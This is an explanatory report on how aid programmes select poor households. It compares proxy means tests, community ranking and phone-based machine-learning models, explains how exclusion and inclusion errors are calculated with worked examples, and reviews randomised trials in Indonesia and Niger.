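# Measuring exclusion errors when machine learning decides who receives aid

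## How aid programmes choose recipients and where machine learning enters

Poverty targeting means selecting some people or households, usually the poorest, to receive aid that a programme cannot afford to give to everyone. Cash transfers alone reached 1.36 billion people through 962 programmes in 2020, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026). Every selection method makes exclusion errors, which leave out poor people, and inclusion errors, which give aid to people who are not poor. Since the 1980s many governments have selected recipients with statistical formulas. Some now use machine learning, in which software fits a prediction rule to a large set of examples instead of following a rule that an official wrote.

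### Why officials cannot check incomes

In rich countries, the government knows what most people earn because their employers report it. This fails in low- and middle-income countries because, as Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2024) explain in *Social Protection in the Developing World*, most workers there either work informally, with no employer who files a return, or earn too little to come within the income tax system. Pritadrajati (2026), in *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?*, gives examples of people who may leave almost no record: someone who sells food from home, a seasonal worker at harvest, a relative who helps in the family business without a wage. Farming families also eat part of what they grow, which no payslip records. Asking people directly doesn't solve the problem, because a programme that pays everyone who reports a low income gives better-off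 people a reason to report one.

Older official records are a poor substitute. Only half of the poorest countries had completed a census in the previous ten years, according to Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. They worked with the government of Togo, in West Africa, on emergency cash payments during the COVID-19 pandemic. Togo's latest census dated from 2011 and held no information on household wealth.

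Programmes with limited budgets must then choose whom to pay. The rural stage of Togo's programme, Novissi, had money for 29% of the people who registered in the eligible areas. In southern Bangladesh, the charity GiveDirectly and the government gave about $300 each to 22,000 households, aiming to reach the poorest 21% in three sub-districts (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*). A fixed share like this is the programme's quota, and within it, paying one household means not paying another.

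### Consumption as the standard of poverty

Counting errors requires a standard for who is actually poor. The usual one is consumption, the value of what a household uses per person per day. In *Poverty Mapping*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) list other definitions, based on what people are able to do with their lives, on social exclusion, and on poor people's own account of poverty, but note that the monetary definition, by income or consumption, remains the most widely recognised. Consumption suits farming families better than income does because it varies less between harvest and the lean season and includes home-grown food.

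Measuring a household's spending takes a long interview. For Togo's national survey of 2018–2019, interviewers spent about three hours with each of some 6,000 households and recorded spending on more than 200 food and non-food items. Statisticians then adjusted the total for local prices and divided it by household size, counting members in adult equivalents. The Bangladesh study divided by a headcount instead. A household counts as poor if the result is below a fixed line, such as the international poverty line of $3 a day, or if the household is among the poorest share of the population, such as the poorest 21%.

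Governments cannot afford to repeat such interviews with every applicant, and *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) adds that applicants have strong incentives to under-report once aid depends on their answers. Programmes therefore measure consumption in a sample, where respondents have little reason to lie, and choose recipients using information that is cheaper to collect.

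### The methods of selection

The methods are easier to compare using an invented household. A couple in a Bangladeshi village find farm work at harvest. They live with four children and a widowed grandmother in a two-room house with a tin roof. The family owns no land or fridge, and all seven share one basic phone.

Geographic targeting makes everyone eligible in the areas that officials rank as poorest. It therefore includes landowners in those areas and excludes families in richer areas who are as poor as those receiving aid. Officials rank areas using survey and census data or, where these are limited, estimates from satellite images. For Togo, researchers had estimated the relative wealth of each 2.4-by-2.4-kilometre square, and the government picked the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units.

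Under categorical targeting, officials pay everyone of a certain age, condition or occupation. A social pension for the elderly would reach the grandmother and perhaps, through her, the children. Novissi first paid people in and around the capital who had declared an informal occupation, such as vendor, hairdresser or taxi driver, when they registered to vote. An occupational rule is quick to apply to an existing list, but one occupation can include both poor and comfortable people.

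Under self-selection, aid comes with a condition that puts off people who need it less. India's rural employment scheme offers up to 100 days of paid manual labour a year, which the couple would probably accept in the months without farm work and a shopkeeper would not. The condition burdens poor people too. In a study that Banerjee and colleagues review, participants in the state of Bihar estimated that they had given up other earnings worth 30–35% of what the scheme paid them. A milder version only requires people to apply, on the theory that those who expect to be refused will not bother.

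The proxy means test (PMT) is a formula that predicts consumption from facts an interviewer can easily observe. Chile introduced the first in the 1980s, and such tests are now common: Banerjee and colleagues give Colombia, Peru, the Philippines, Pakistan and Egypt as well-known examples. It needs two sets of data. Statisticians start with a sample survey that records both consumption and the observable facts, and from it they estimate a weight for each fact:

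predicted log consumption = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is a fact, such as the number of household members or whether there is a fridge, and each b is its weight. Interviewers then collect only these facts from everyone who might qualify. Suppose, with invented weights, that the formula starts at 2.00, subtracts 0.08 for each member, and adds 0.20 for a fridge and 0.15 for a cement roof. The family of seven scores 2.00 − 0.56 = 1.44, which converts to about $4.20 per person per day. A family of four with a fridge and a cement roof scores 2.03, or about $7.60. The programme pays the households with the lowest predictions, up to its quota.

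The Poverty Probability Index, a shorter relative of the PMT, is a scorecard of ten questions. In Bangladesh, they cover such things as the walls, the toilet and the highest school grade anyone at home has completed. By 2017 there were versions for 60 countries, and nearly 600 organisations used them, according to *Household poverty classification in data-scarce environments* (2017). Another shorter relative, the asset index, needs no consumption data. It weights each possession by how strongly owning it varies with owning the others across households.

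In community-based targeting (CBT), residents rank their neighbours. The Bangladesh study followed the procedure of BRAC, a large Bangladeshi charity. Staff split big neighbourhoods into segments of 50 to 100 households and gathered 12 to 25 residents from each, including women, students, farmers and labourers. The residents drew a map of every household, wrote each one on an index card and arranged the cards along a string from poorest to richest. They knew that the poorest fifth would receive a small payment. Neighbours may know that the father of the invented family has been ill all year, which no formula includes, but their ranking may also be affected by whether they like him. The instructions for the meeting referred to "socio-economic status", which residents may not take to mean consumption per head.

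Phone-based targeting replaces both the interview and the meeting with a prediction from mobile phone use, so the assessment of all seven family members depends on how their one phone is used.

Programmes often combine methods. In its rural stage, Novissi limited aid to the 100 poorest cantons, required people to register themselves by phone, and then used a model based on phone data to choose recipients from those who registered.

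### Social registries

To use a PMT or a categorical rule, a programme needs a list of households. Many governments keep one in a social registry, a database of households and their characteristics that they use to decide eligibility, often for several programmes. Unlike a list of beneficiaries, it includes people who receive nothing. Guven, Yeachuri and Almenfi (2025), in *Global Insights on Social Registries*, gathered information on 131 countries and found registries in 62 of them, with records on more than 1.1 billion people. Chile's registry serves 116 programmes.

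Coverage averages about 41% of the population in these countries but ranges from under 1% to 100%. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite an earlier review of PMT registries that found median coverage of only 21% of households. Gaps in coverage matter for exclusion errors because a formula cannot rank a household without data on it.

Governments fill registries in two main ways. A static registry depends on mass surveys, and households usually cannot join between surveys. Registries that rely wholly or partly on such surveys are updated every 3.7 years on average. A dynamic registry lets people apply at any time or draws fresh information from other government databases, such as tax, vehicle and land records. Türkiye used its dynamic registry to raise coverage from 50% to 70% of the population within weeks during the pandemic.

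### Where machine learning enters

The word "algorithm" covers three quite different uses in this field, and they can exclude people for different reasons.

One use of machine learning is to fit the PMT formula. The interviewer's questions stay the same, and only the calculation changes. Ordinary regression finds the weights that best fit the surveyed households, whereas machine-learning methods aim to predict well for households outside the survey, which is what a programme needs. Lasso regression, for instance, penalises large weights and so drops facts that add little, while a random forest averages many decision trees and can capture combinations of facts that a simple sum misses. Aiken and colleagues tried both in Bangladesh on 45 household characteristics, alongside two more conventional regressions. Interviewers may barely notice the change. When statisticians refitted the Poverty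 Probability Index, they kept its ten questions and a scoring method simple enough that interviewers never had to multiply.

A more radical use of machine learning is to predict poverty from satellite images or from data that people generate without being interviewed, chiefly phone records. Satellite models generally describe places, so they support geographic targeting. Phone models score individual subscribers, so a household without a phone can miss out however good the model is.

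Machine learning can also score people in government databases or match records that belong to the same person. Pritadrajati points out that it could make reassessment cheaper and more frequent by drawing on updated employment and income records. Matching is difficult when names have several spellings and identity numbers are missing or wrong. A false match can add a stranger's car to a poor family's file, making the family look too rich for aid even though every answer it gave was true.

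### How researchers build a phone-based model

The procedure resembles a PMT but uses data on phone behaviour instead of roofs and fridges. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) applied it to an anti-poverty programme in Afghanistan. The Togo and Bangladesh studies describe the steps in the most detail.

Targeting aid with phone data begins with a survey of a sample of phone users to find out how poor they are. In Bangladesh, interviewers measured the consumption of 5,006 households in person. The pandemic ruled that out for Togo's rural programme, so in September 2020 researchers surveyed subscribers by phone and obtained 8,915 usable interviews. The interviews lasted about 40 minutes, which was too short to measure consumption, so the researchers calculated a proxy means test (PMT) score for each respondent instead. The phone model for this programme therefore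 predicted estimated rather than measured consumption.

Researchers then need consent to link the answers to phone records, which they obtained from respondents in both countries. In Bangladesh the telecoms regulator also gave permission. Staff at the four phone companies there ran the researchers' code on their own premises and passed on only anonymised summaries, so the researchers never saw the raw records.

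Call detail records are an operator's log of who contacted whom, when, for how long and through which tower, without the content. Togo's data for 2020 also included mobile data use and mobile money transactions. Researchers use phone numbers to link survey respondents to these logs, but some links fail. In Togo's earlier national survey, 75% of households gave a number and 90% of those numbers appeared in the logs, which left 68% of households with usable data. In Bangladesh the share was 94%. Where a household there had several phones, researchers used the one belonging to its most senior member.

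Software next turns each log into numbers called features, between 857 and 1,042 per subscriber in Togo and 1,578 in Bangladesh. They include the number of different people a subscriber contacts, the number of towers the phone connects to, the share of calls from each district, the size of top-ups, and the mobile money balance before and after each payment. No single feature has to be a strong indicator of poverty.

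Both teams combined the features by gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. A decision tree sorts people into groups by a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether they top up by more than a certain amount, and predicts the same value for everyone in a group. Boosting starts with one guess for everybody, say the sample average of $2.50 a day, and fits a small tree to the errors, which are the differences between that guess and each respondent's surveyed figure. It then adjusts each person's estimate by a fraction of their group's average error. If a man who really consumes $1.50 lands in a group that averages $0.60 below the guess, and the fraction is one-tenth, his estimate falls to $2.44. The procedure then recalculates everyone's errors, fits another tree to them, and repeats. In Togo the researchers tried models of 20 to 100 trees, each with at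 most 20 groups.

A model that uses a thousand features from a few thousand respondents can easily fit chance patterns in the sample. Researchers therefore run a held-out test, which checks the predictions on households they did not use to fit the model. In Togo they divided the sample into five parts and predicted each part with a model fitted to the other four. In Bangladesh they fitted the model to a random 75% of households, checked it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times.

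The finished model can score people whom nobody interviewed. In Togo it produced an estimate for every subscriber on the two networks, which had 5.83 million active numbers between March and September 2020. The consent from the phone survey covered only its participants.

The programme then ranks candidates by score and pays those with the lowest scores. Novissi used mobile money to pay the registered subscribers with the lowest estimates in the 100 poorest cantons. In Bangladesh, the government's digital agency sent the phone companies coded numbers for the selected households, and the companies decoded them so that GiveDirectly could make the payments. Households without a phone were ranked last.

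## How inclusion and exclusion errors are defined and calculated

To count a method's mistakes, researchers need to know whether each household in a test is poor according to the consumption survey and whether the method selected it. These two facts sort the households into four groups.

| | Selected | Not selected |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | A: poor household paid | B: poor household missed |
| Not poor | C: non-poor household paid | D: non-poor household left out |

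The four basic measures are ratios of these counts:

exclusion error = B ÷ (A + B)

recall = A ÷ (A + B)

inclusion error = C ÷ (A + C)

precision = A ÷ (A + C)

Recall is the share of poor households that receive money and exclusion error is the share that do not, so they add up to 1. Precision is the share of recipient households that are poor and inclusion error is the share that are not, so they also add up to 1. An agency that checks only its own list of recipients can find the recipients who are not poor (C). It cannot find the poor households it missed (B), because they are not on the list. Finding them takes a survey of people outside the programme.

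Sometimes the quota equals the share of households that count as poor, as in Bangladesh, where both were 21%. A + C then equals A + B, so C equals B and the two errors are the same fraction. Each place given to a non-poor household is one that a poor household loses. Because the two errors are equal, Aiken and colleagues could report a single figure for recall and precision.

### An example with 1,000 households

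This example uses 1,000 households, 210 of them poor, and a programme with 210 places. The recall rates below come from the Bangladesh study, and the household counts are calculated from them.

| Method | Recall | Poor households paid | Poor households missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMT | 52% | 109 | 101 |
| Phone-based targeting | 32% | 67 | 143 |
| CBT | 26% | 55 | 155 |
| Random choice | 21% | 44 | 166 |

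The PMT pays 101 non-poor households, the same as the number of poor households it misses.

The last row shows a lottery, the baseline that any method has to beat. The lottery gives every household a 21% chance of selection, so it finds about 21% of the poor without any information about them. Compared with the lottery, the PMT finds 65 more poor households, the phone model 23 more and the community ranking 11 more. A lottery's recall rises with the quota. With Togo's quota of 29%, it would find 29% of the poor, and a programme that paid half the population by lottery could report recall of 50%.

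Some studies also report accuracy, the share of all households that a method puts in the right group, or (A + D) ÷ 1,000 here. Accuracy is a poor guide when most of the population is not poor. The PMT gets 798 households right, or 80%, but a programme that paid nobody would get all 790 non-poor households right and reach 79%, compared with 71% for the phone model.

Researchers define "inclusion error" in two ways. The usual formula divides non-poor recipients by all recipients, while Verme (2025), in *Predicting Poverty*, divides them by all non-poor households, C ÷ (C + D). With 101 non-poor recipients, the PMT has an inclusion error of 48% by the usual formula and 13% by Verme's. Both approaches use the same formula for exclusion error.

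### When there are fewer places than poor households

A perfect ranking would have produced no errors in that example, because there was a place for every poor household. Many programmes have fewer places than poor households. In Togo, for instance, more than half the population lives below the poverty line, compared with Novissi's rural quota of 29%.

Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 households are poor and the programme still has 210 places. Even a perfect ranking leaves out 190 poor households, or 47.5% of them. In general, when the quota is smaller than the share of households that are poor:

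lowest possible exclusion error = 1 − (quota ÷ share who are poor) = 1 − (0.21 ÷ 0.40) = 0.475

If an imperfect method fills only 130 of the 210 places with poor households, it misses 270 of the 400, an exclusion error of 67.5%. Even a perfect method would have missed 190 households, because the budget covers only 210 places. The other 80 omissions come from ranking errors, which gave those places to non-poor households. A better model could reach at most 80 more poor households, and reaching the other 190 would require a larger budget.

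The *prediction-access ratio* is the gain from slightly more places in a programme divided by the gain from slightly better prediction. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) applies it to finding the poorest people. A ratio below 1 means that better prediction brings the larger gain. The ratio leaves out prices, so a planner still has to compare it with the cost of an extra place and the cost of a better model. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) studies a setting where the aim is to help those who would benefit most. There, extra places are worth far more than better prediction once resources are very tight and the model explains even a small part of the differences between people.

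Counting errors against a broad poverty line can also hide a failure to put the poorest people first. Leite and Kanth, in *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, a World Bank book, imagine ten people with incomes of $6, $8, $11, $15, $21 and so on up to $100. The poverty line is $20, so four people are poor, and the government has $30 to split between two of them. Whether it pays the people on $6 and $8 or those on $11 and $15, the exclusion error is 50% and the inclusion error is zero. Paying all ten people brings the exclusion error to zero, but each gets only $3 and nobody crosses the line.

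Leite and Kanth recommend counting errors against the group that the programme set out to reach, here the poorest two. The exclusion error is then 0% for the first choice and 100% for the second. This is the fair way to judge a selection method, but it is less fair for judging a government's effort, because a programme can have an exclusion error of 0% while half of the poor receive nothing. Readers need the error measured against both the target group and all the poor, or at least the quota and the poverty rate so that they can work out one from the other.

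### Why published rates are hard to compare

Error rates for Bolsa Escola, a Brazilian programme of the early 2000s, depend heavily on which households are counted and which income line defines the poor. The programme paid families with children aged 7 to 14 whose monthly income was below R$90 per person. Leite and Kanth find that it missed 74% of the poor in 2004 when all Brazilian households are counted and a general poverty line is used. But about 40% of the households below the R$90 limit had no child of the right age and so were ineligible. When only households with children of that age are counted and the R$90 limit is used as the line, the exclusion error falls to 51%. The inclusion error rises from 25% to 41%, because the R$90 limit is lower than the general poverty line and more recipients therefore count as non-poor.

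Rankings of programmes by exclusion error also need caution. In a Church of Sweden review of poverty targeting, the errors range from 44% for Brazil's Bolsa Família to 97% for Rwanda's Vision 2020 Umurenge Programme, but each rate refers to that programme's own intended recipients, and those groups differ. Programme size matters too. A lottery that paid 5% of a population would leave out about 95% of its poor, so it is hard to judge the selection method from the 97% figure without knowing how many places there were to fill.

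Some programmes fill a quota, while others pay everyone whose predicted consumption is below a fixed line, however many qualify. Verme points out that ordinary regression produces predictions that are closer together than true incomes. Few households therefore have predictions far below the average, so a low line selects too few households.

Suppose the formula in the example with 210 poor households puts only 120 households below the line, and 90 of them are truly poor. The inclusion error looks good at 25% (30 ÷ 120), but the formula misses 120 of the 210 poor households, an exclusion error of 57%. Researchers writing for the IMF (2017) found this kind of trade-off in a number of African countries, where in most cases the PMT at least halved the inclusion error but left out many of the poor.

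Once the two errors differ, somebody has to decide how much each one matters. Machine-learning researchers often use an F-score, which combines them in a single number:

F₁ = 2A ÷ (2A + B + C)

F₂ = 5A ÷ (5A + 4B + C)

F₁ weights a missed poor household and a non-poor recipient equally, while F₂ gives the missed household four times the weight. In the example with 90 poor households found, F₁ is 0.55 and F₂ is 0.47. When the quota equals the share of households that are poor, B equals C and both scores equal recall, so they add no further information.

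### Scores for the whole ranking

Recall is calculated at a single quota, so last year's recall may be of little help if next year's budget is larger or another ministry wants to use the same scores for a smaller programme. AUC and Spearman correlation use the whole ranking instead.

A five-household example shows how AUC works. From poorest to richest, the households are A, B, C, D and E, and only A and B are poor. A method ranks them A, C, B, D, E, putting C ahead of B. The table shows what happens as the programme adds places one at a time.

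| Places | Household added | Share of the poor selected | Share of the non-poor selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | C | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | B | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | D | 1 | 2/3 |
| 5 | E | 1 | 1 |

Plotting the third column against the fourth gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and AUC is the area under it. Here the area is (1/2 × 1/3) + (1 × 2/3) = 5/6, or 0.83.

AUC is also the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen poor household as poorer than a randomly chosen non-poor one. The example has six such pairs, and the method ranks all of them correctly except B and C, which again gives 5/6. Random selection would get half of the pairs right on average, so its AUC is 0.5. The weakness of AUC is that it covers every possible quota, including ones of 70% or 90% that the programme will never be able to afford.

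Spearman correlation doesn't use a poverty line at all. It compares each household's true position with its predicted position and squares the difference, d, so that large displacements cost much more than small ones. With n households and no ties:

Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

In the ranking A, C, B, D, E, households B and C are each one place out of position. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the rank correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9.

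Suppose a second method ranks the same households B, A, E, D, C. Its squared rank differences add up to 10, so its correlation is only 0.5. Yet if the programme has two places, the second method pays both poor households, while the first misses B. Most of the second method's mistakes are among the better-off, where they don't affect who gets paid. A similar reversal occurred in Bangladesh, where people's ratings of their own households had a higher Spearman correlation than the average of everyone's ratings (0.40 against 0.32) but slightly lower recall (30% against 31%). A programme with a known quota should therefore look at recall first, and use the other two scores to see whether a method would still lead if the budget changed.

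### How poor the missed households are

Missing a family just below the poverty line counts the same in recall as missing a family with almost nothing. In Leite and Kanth's ten-person example, four people are below the $20 line, on $6, $8, $11 and $15. Giving $15 each to the poorest two or to the other two lifts two people over the line and leaves two poor, so the exclusion error and the fall in the poverty rate are the same. Before any payment, the four poor people are $40 short of the line in total. Paying the poorest two reduces this shortfall to $14, while paying the other two reduces it to $26.

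Economists call that total the poverty gap. Another approach is to give every dollar a weight according to who receives it. In the index that Leite and Kanth describe, the weight is:

weight = (poverty line ÷ recipient's income)^ε

The exponent ε expresses how strongly one prefers to help the poorest. At ε = 0, a dollar counts the same whoever gets it. At ε = 1, a dollar for the person on $6 counts 3.3 times as much as a dollar for someone on the line. The average weight is then 2.9 when the money goes to the two poorest people and 1.6 when it goes to the people on $11 and $15. Choosing ε is a moral judgement that data cannot settle, so careful researchers report the result for several values.

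Coverage by tenth of the population is a cruder measure but easier to explain to a minister. Leite and Kanth plot the share of each tenth that receives benefits from one PMT programme, which is 65% for the poorest tenth and 39% for the next. The programme misses 35% of the poorest tenth, which a single exclusion error for all poor households wouldn't show.

Accounting for the depth of poverty can change which targeting method looks best. *Targeting Social Safety Nets*, a study of nine programmes in the Sahel, found that proxy means tests (PMTs) were better than community selection at reaching the households with the lowest consumption per head. On measures that account for how poor people are, PMTs differed little from community selection, a lottery, or paying everyone.

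### The survey as the standard of truth

All of these scores depend on the survey identifying the poor correctly, but surveys often make mistakes, for example when a respondent forgets a purchase or the interview falls in the week of a wedding. Suppose the survey lists 210 households as poor, but 40 of them are not, and it omits 40 that are. A method that selected exactly the 210 poor households would include only 170 of those on the survey's list, so its measured exclusion error would be 19%, even though it missed no poor households.

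Random errors in the consumption data make every method look worse than it is. The usual evaluation of a proxy means test assumes that the errors are random, and Gazeaud's *A very poor means test?* examines whether this assumption has made such formulas look better than they are. If a survey systematically misstates the consumption of certain kinds of household, a formula fitted to it will reproduce the bias, and a test on other households from the same survey will count the biased predictions as correct.

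Gazeaud's survey experiment in Tanzania, *Proxy Means Testing Vulnerability to Measurement Errors?*, found that non-random measurement errors cut the formula's predictive performance by 5 to 27%. They also raised the number of targeting errors by 10 to 34% when a fixed poverty line determined who was poor. They had a smaller effect on the ranking of households, so programmes that use a quota are less affected, since they depend only on the ranking.

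Measured errors also depend on when the survey takes place. Leite and Kanth describe a family that spends its cash transfer on poultry and is earning more when a national survey takes place two years later. It appears in the survey as an inclusion error, although it was poor when the programme selected it. Another family loses its income a few days before the interview and hasn't yet applied for help. It appears as an exclusion error, although no official has turned it down.

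Researchers without consumption data sometimes evaluate one proxy against another. In rural Togo, the benchmark was a PMT that explained about 48% of the variation in consumption. Such a test can overstate the accuracy of a model trained on the same proxy. The family of seven whose father has been ill all year might have a PMT score that is too high. If the phone model, trained on PMT scores, makes the same mistake, the test counts the family's exclusion as correct. A method that detected the family's hardship would be counted as wrong.

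Even a perfect consumption survey may not measure what a programme is meant to address. Ravallion (2008), in *Miss-targeted or miss-measured?*, noted that administrators may define poverty more broadly than the economist who evaluates them. The paper proposed a method for testing whether a programme's ratings hold up when that difference is taken into account, and applied it to China's main urban anti-poverty programme. Of the 155 households that community ranking misses in the example, some were missed by mistake, but neighbours may have thought others less needy for reasons that consumption doesn't capture. In the Sahel study, the PMTs' advantage also faded when the researchers used food security instead of consumption as the standard.

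Exclusion error also depends on whether households or people are counted. The Bangladesh study counted households, while the Togo study counted individual phone users because Novissi paid individuals. If four poor households have seven, six, three and two members, a method that misses the two small ones has an exclusion error of 50% by household but 28% by person. A method that misses the two large ones has errors of 50% and 72%. Poor families are often large, so a formula that favours big households, as the Bangladesh PMT did, will probably have a lower exclusion error when people are counted.

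Researchers testing a phone model often drop households that have no phone records, which can overstate recall. Suppose 60 of the 210 poor households have no usable records and the model finds 75 of the other 150. A study of only the households with usable records would report recall of 50%, but the programme's actual recall would be 75 ÷ 210, or 36%.

The households that drop out differ systematically from the rest. In Togo's national survey, those that gave no phone number consumed an average of $1.75 a day, against $2.56 for those that gave one. In Bangladesh, by contrast, Aiken and colleagues kept households without a phone score in the count but ranked them last, so every poor household among them counted as missed unless the quota reached the end of the list.

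## Randomised trials of survey formulas against community selection

Records of existing programmes cannot show whether a PMT or community selection misses fewer poor people, because governments don't choose their methods at random. A 2004 review of 111 anti-poverty programmes found that the two methods directed money to the poor about equally well. But governments often use community selection where the state is weak, and a PMT would have done badly there too, as Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012) point out in *Targeting the Poor*. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning methods to villages by lottery. Trials in Indonesia and Niger did this with real payments, and their results are the baseline for judging a machine-learning model.

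### Error rates in Indonesia

In late 2008, Alatas and colleagues and Indonesia's statistics bureau began a trial in 640 neighbourhoods, each from a different village, in three provinces. The average neighbourhood had 54 households. They randomly assigned 209 neighbourhoods to a proxy means test, 214 to community-based targeting and 217 to a hybrid of the two. Each selected household received a single payment of about $3, a little more than a labourer's daily wage.

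In the PMT neighbourhoods, interviewers recorded 49 facts about every household. The bureau fitted separate formulas for each district, which explained 48% of the variation in consumption on average. In the CBT neighbourhoods, residents considered households in random order and ranked them by placing cards along a string, as in Bangladesh. About 45% of households sent someone to take part. In the hybrid group, residents first ranked every household. Interviewers then applied the PMT to the poorest-ranked households, covering one and a half times as many households as there were places.

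Before the selection began, a separate survey firm measured the consumption of 5,756 households without mentioning the programme. The researchers counted households as poor if their consumption was below about $2 a day, adjusted for local prices. About 30% of households received the payment. In the table, the PMT column gives the measured rates, and the figures in the other two columns are those rates plus the estimated differences.

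| | PMT | CBT | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All households wrongly paid or left out | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Exclusion error, all poor households | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Exclusion error, poorer half of the poor | 48% | 47% | 47% |
| Exclusion error, better-off half of the poor | 55% | 60% | 58% |
| Non-poor households that were paid | 18% | 23% | 22% |

Every method missed more than half of the poor, but all did better than a lottery for 30% of households, which would miss about 70%. The PMT had a lower exclusion error than CBT, but the difference could be due to chance, as the margin of error runs from about 3 points in favour of CBT to 8 points in favour of the PMT. The difference in the last row is more reliable and comes mostly from households just above the poverty line. That row gives non-poor recipients as a share of all non-poor households, as Verme does. The usual formula divides by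 all recipients instead, which gives about 44% across the whole trial.

The design also limited the PMT's accuracy. Neighbours can rank households within their own neighbourhood, but their rankings don't show whether one neighbourhood is poorer than another, so the researchers fixed the number of beneficiaries in each neighbourhood in advance for all three methods. A PMT predicts each household's consumption, so it could have allocated more places to poorer neighbourhoods. Alatas and colleagues calculate that a PMT used in this way would have had an error rate 6 percentage points lower than the community methods.

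Even so, the choice of method would have changed poverty very little. The researchers simulated a transfer of 100,000 rupiah (about $10) a month, the size of Indonesia's national cash programme. The transfer cut the simulated poverty rate from 33.9% to 31.5% with the PMT and to 32.0% with CBT, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Error rates in Niger

Premand and Schnitzer (2018), in *Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, describe a trial in Niger's national cash transfer programme, which paid about $20 a month for two years. The trial covered 318 villages that public lotteries had already admitted to the programme. A second lottery assigned each village to a PMT, to CBT or to a formula for food insecurity. The food insecurity formula used similar household facts to the PMT, but predicted how often a family would eat and how varied its meals would be in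 the lean season before harvest.

In Niger, CBT used committees instead of an open ranking. Each village chose three committees of five people: one of leaders, one of women who were not leaders, and one mixed group of non-leaders. Each committee ranked the households separately, and the programme averaged the three rankings.

The PMT selected households with lower consumption. Its recipients consumed 15% less per person than CBT recipients, and 93% of them were below the national poverty line, compared with 85% under CBT. CBT recipients were no more likely to be poor than the households CBT left out, 85% of which were also below the line. CBT recipients consumed only about 4% less per person than those households, a difference that could be due to chance. In the PMT villages, recipients consumed about 23% less than the households left out.

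Inclusion errors are less certain because the paper gives two sets of figures. Both count roughly 43% of households as poor, the share the programme could pay. In one set, the inclusion error is 39% for the PMT, 42% for CBT and 45% for the food formula. A table describing the recipients implies errors of 50%, 58% and 52% respectively. The PMT has the lowest error in both sets, but in the second, CBT does no better than a lottery, which would give 57%.

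The PMT's advantage did not extend to other measures of hardship. Premand and Schnitzer found no consistent differences between the methods in recipients' assets, livestock, income, food insecurity or child malnutrition. The formula built to predict food insecurity in the lean season failed to find food-insecure households, but the researchers measured food insecurity after the harvest, when it is usually lowest.

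They also compared recipients three to five months after payments began. PMT recipients had gained more than CBT recipients in the variety and frequency of their meals, by about 11%, and in how many months their own harvest lasted. The lottery does not fully remove bias from this comparison because the two methods chose different kinds of household, and the difference in meals is only weakly significant.

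### Why neighbours choose different people

Alatas and colleagues tested the common worry that powerful residents steer CBT money to their friends and relatives. They limited a random half of the community meetings to at most seven people, picked by the neighbourhood head. Error rates were the same as in the open meetings. Households related to local leaders were about 7 percentage points less likely to receive money under CBT than under the PMT, regardless of their consumption.

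In Niger, Premand and Schnitzer found that committee members favoured their own households over others of similar welfare. The leaders' committee was 14 percentage points more likely to place its own members' households among the recipients, and the mixed committee 20 points more likely. The women's committee showed no clear bias. Averaging the three rankings reduced the advantage to 8 points, and relatives of committee members were not favoured. Because members made up only about an eighth of a typical village, this favouritism had no significant effect on the overall error rate.

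Committees also knew some households poorly. In Niger, the average sampled household was known to 73% of the other sampled households in its village. In any single committee's ranking, a poor household that everyone knew was 32 to 38 percentage points less likely to be left out than one that nobody knew. This gap disappeared when the programme combined the rankings, which is a strong argument for using more than one committee.

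Fatigue may also reduce accuracy. Meetings in Indonesia lasted 1.7 hours on average, and the error rate was about 6 percentage points lower for the first household considered than for the last. In Niger, inclusion errors were 39% among the first 50 households and 44% among later ones. Neither result is statistically conclusive.

Favouritism cannot explain why Indonesian communities ranked households differently from their consumption, since local leaders did not use the process to their advantage. Fatigue may account for some errors late in the meeting, but tired people would rank more randomly, not by a different standard. Alatas and colleagues conclude that residents had a different idea of poverty. To test this, they compared each method's final ranking with how residents had privately ranked one another and how families had rated themselves on a ladder from poorest to richest. On a scale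 where 1 is complete agreement, community-based targeting agreed less with consumption than the proxy means test did (0.39 against 0.45), but much more with neighbours' private rankings (0.75 against 0.51) and families' ratings of themselves (0.45 against 0.34).

The rankings give some idea of how residents judged poverty. Among households with the same consumption per head, meetings ranked widows about 11 percentile points poorer, or roughly six places in a neighbourhood of 54. They ranked a household twice as large as another about 11 points richer, presumably because people who live together share a roof and a cooking fire. The invented family of seven could lose its place at a meeting because of its size, which the formula counts in its favour. Meetings also ranked families related to leaders as richer than their consumption implied, perhaps because these families could get help in a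 bad month.

Another possibility is that neighbours were trying to judge consumption and misjudged it. They knew some things the formula missed, because among households with the same PMT score, they ranked those that consumed more as better off. But they also ranked poorly educated families as poorer than their consumption warranted, which could reflect either a moral judgement about earning power or too much reliance on a visible clue. Alatas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot entirely rule out missing information as an explanation. In *Welfare Measurement and Poverty Targeting Based on Participatory Wealth Rankings* (2020), Wiegand uses data from an Indonesian field experiment, also finds a systematically different understanding of welfare among residents, and suggests building a poverty measure from their rankings.

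The difference is not clear in Niger, where neighbours ranked 62% of CBT recipients and 59% of PMT recipients among the poorest, a gap that could be chance. In Indonesia, part of the exclusion error measured against consumption may reflect disagreement about who is poor, but there is much less reason to excuse CBT's errors on those grounds in Niger.

Supporters of CBT often say that neighbours notice sudden misfortune, such as the father's illness in the invented family. There is weak support for this from Niger, where the PMT became somewhat more likely than CBT to leave families out as they reported more shocks, such as drought or a death. Trachtman, Permana and Sahadewo (2025) tested the idea directly in *How much do our neighbors really know?* In their experiment in Central Java, people ranked others' welfare and chose who should receive small cash transfers. They found little evidence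 that neighbours' information reflects temporary shocks any better. Participants mostly gave money according to how wealthy they thought people were overall.

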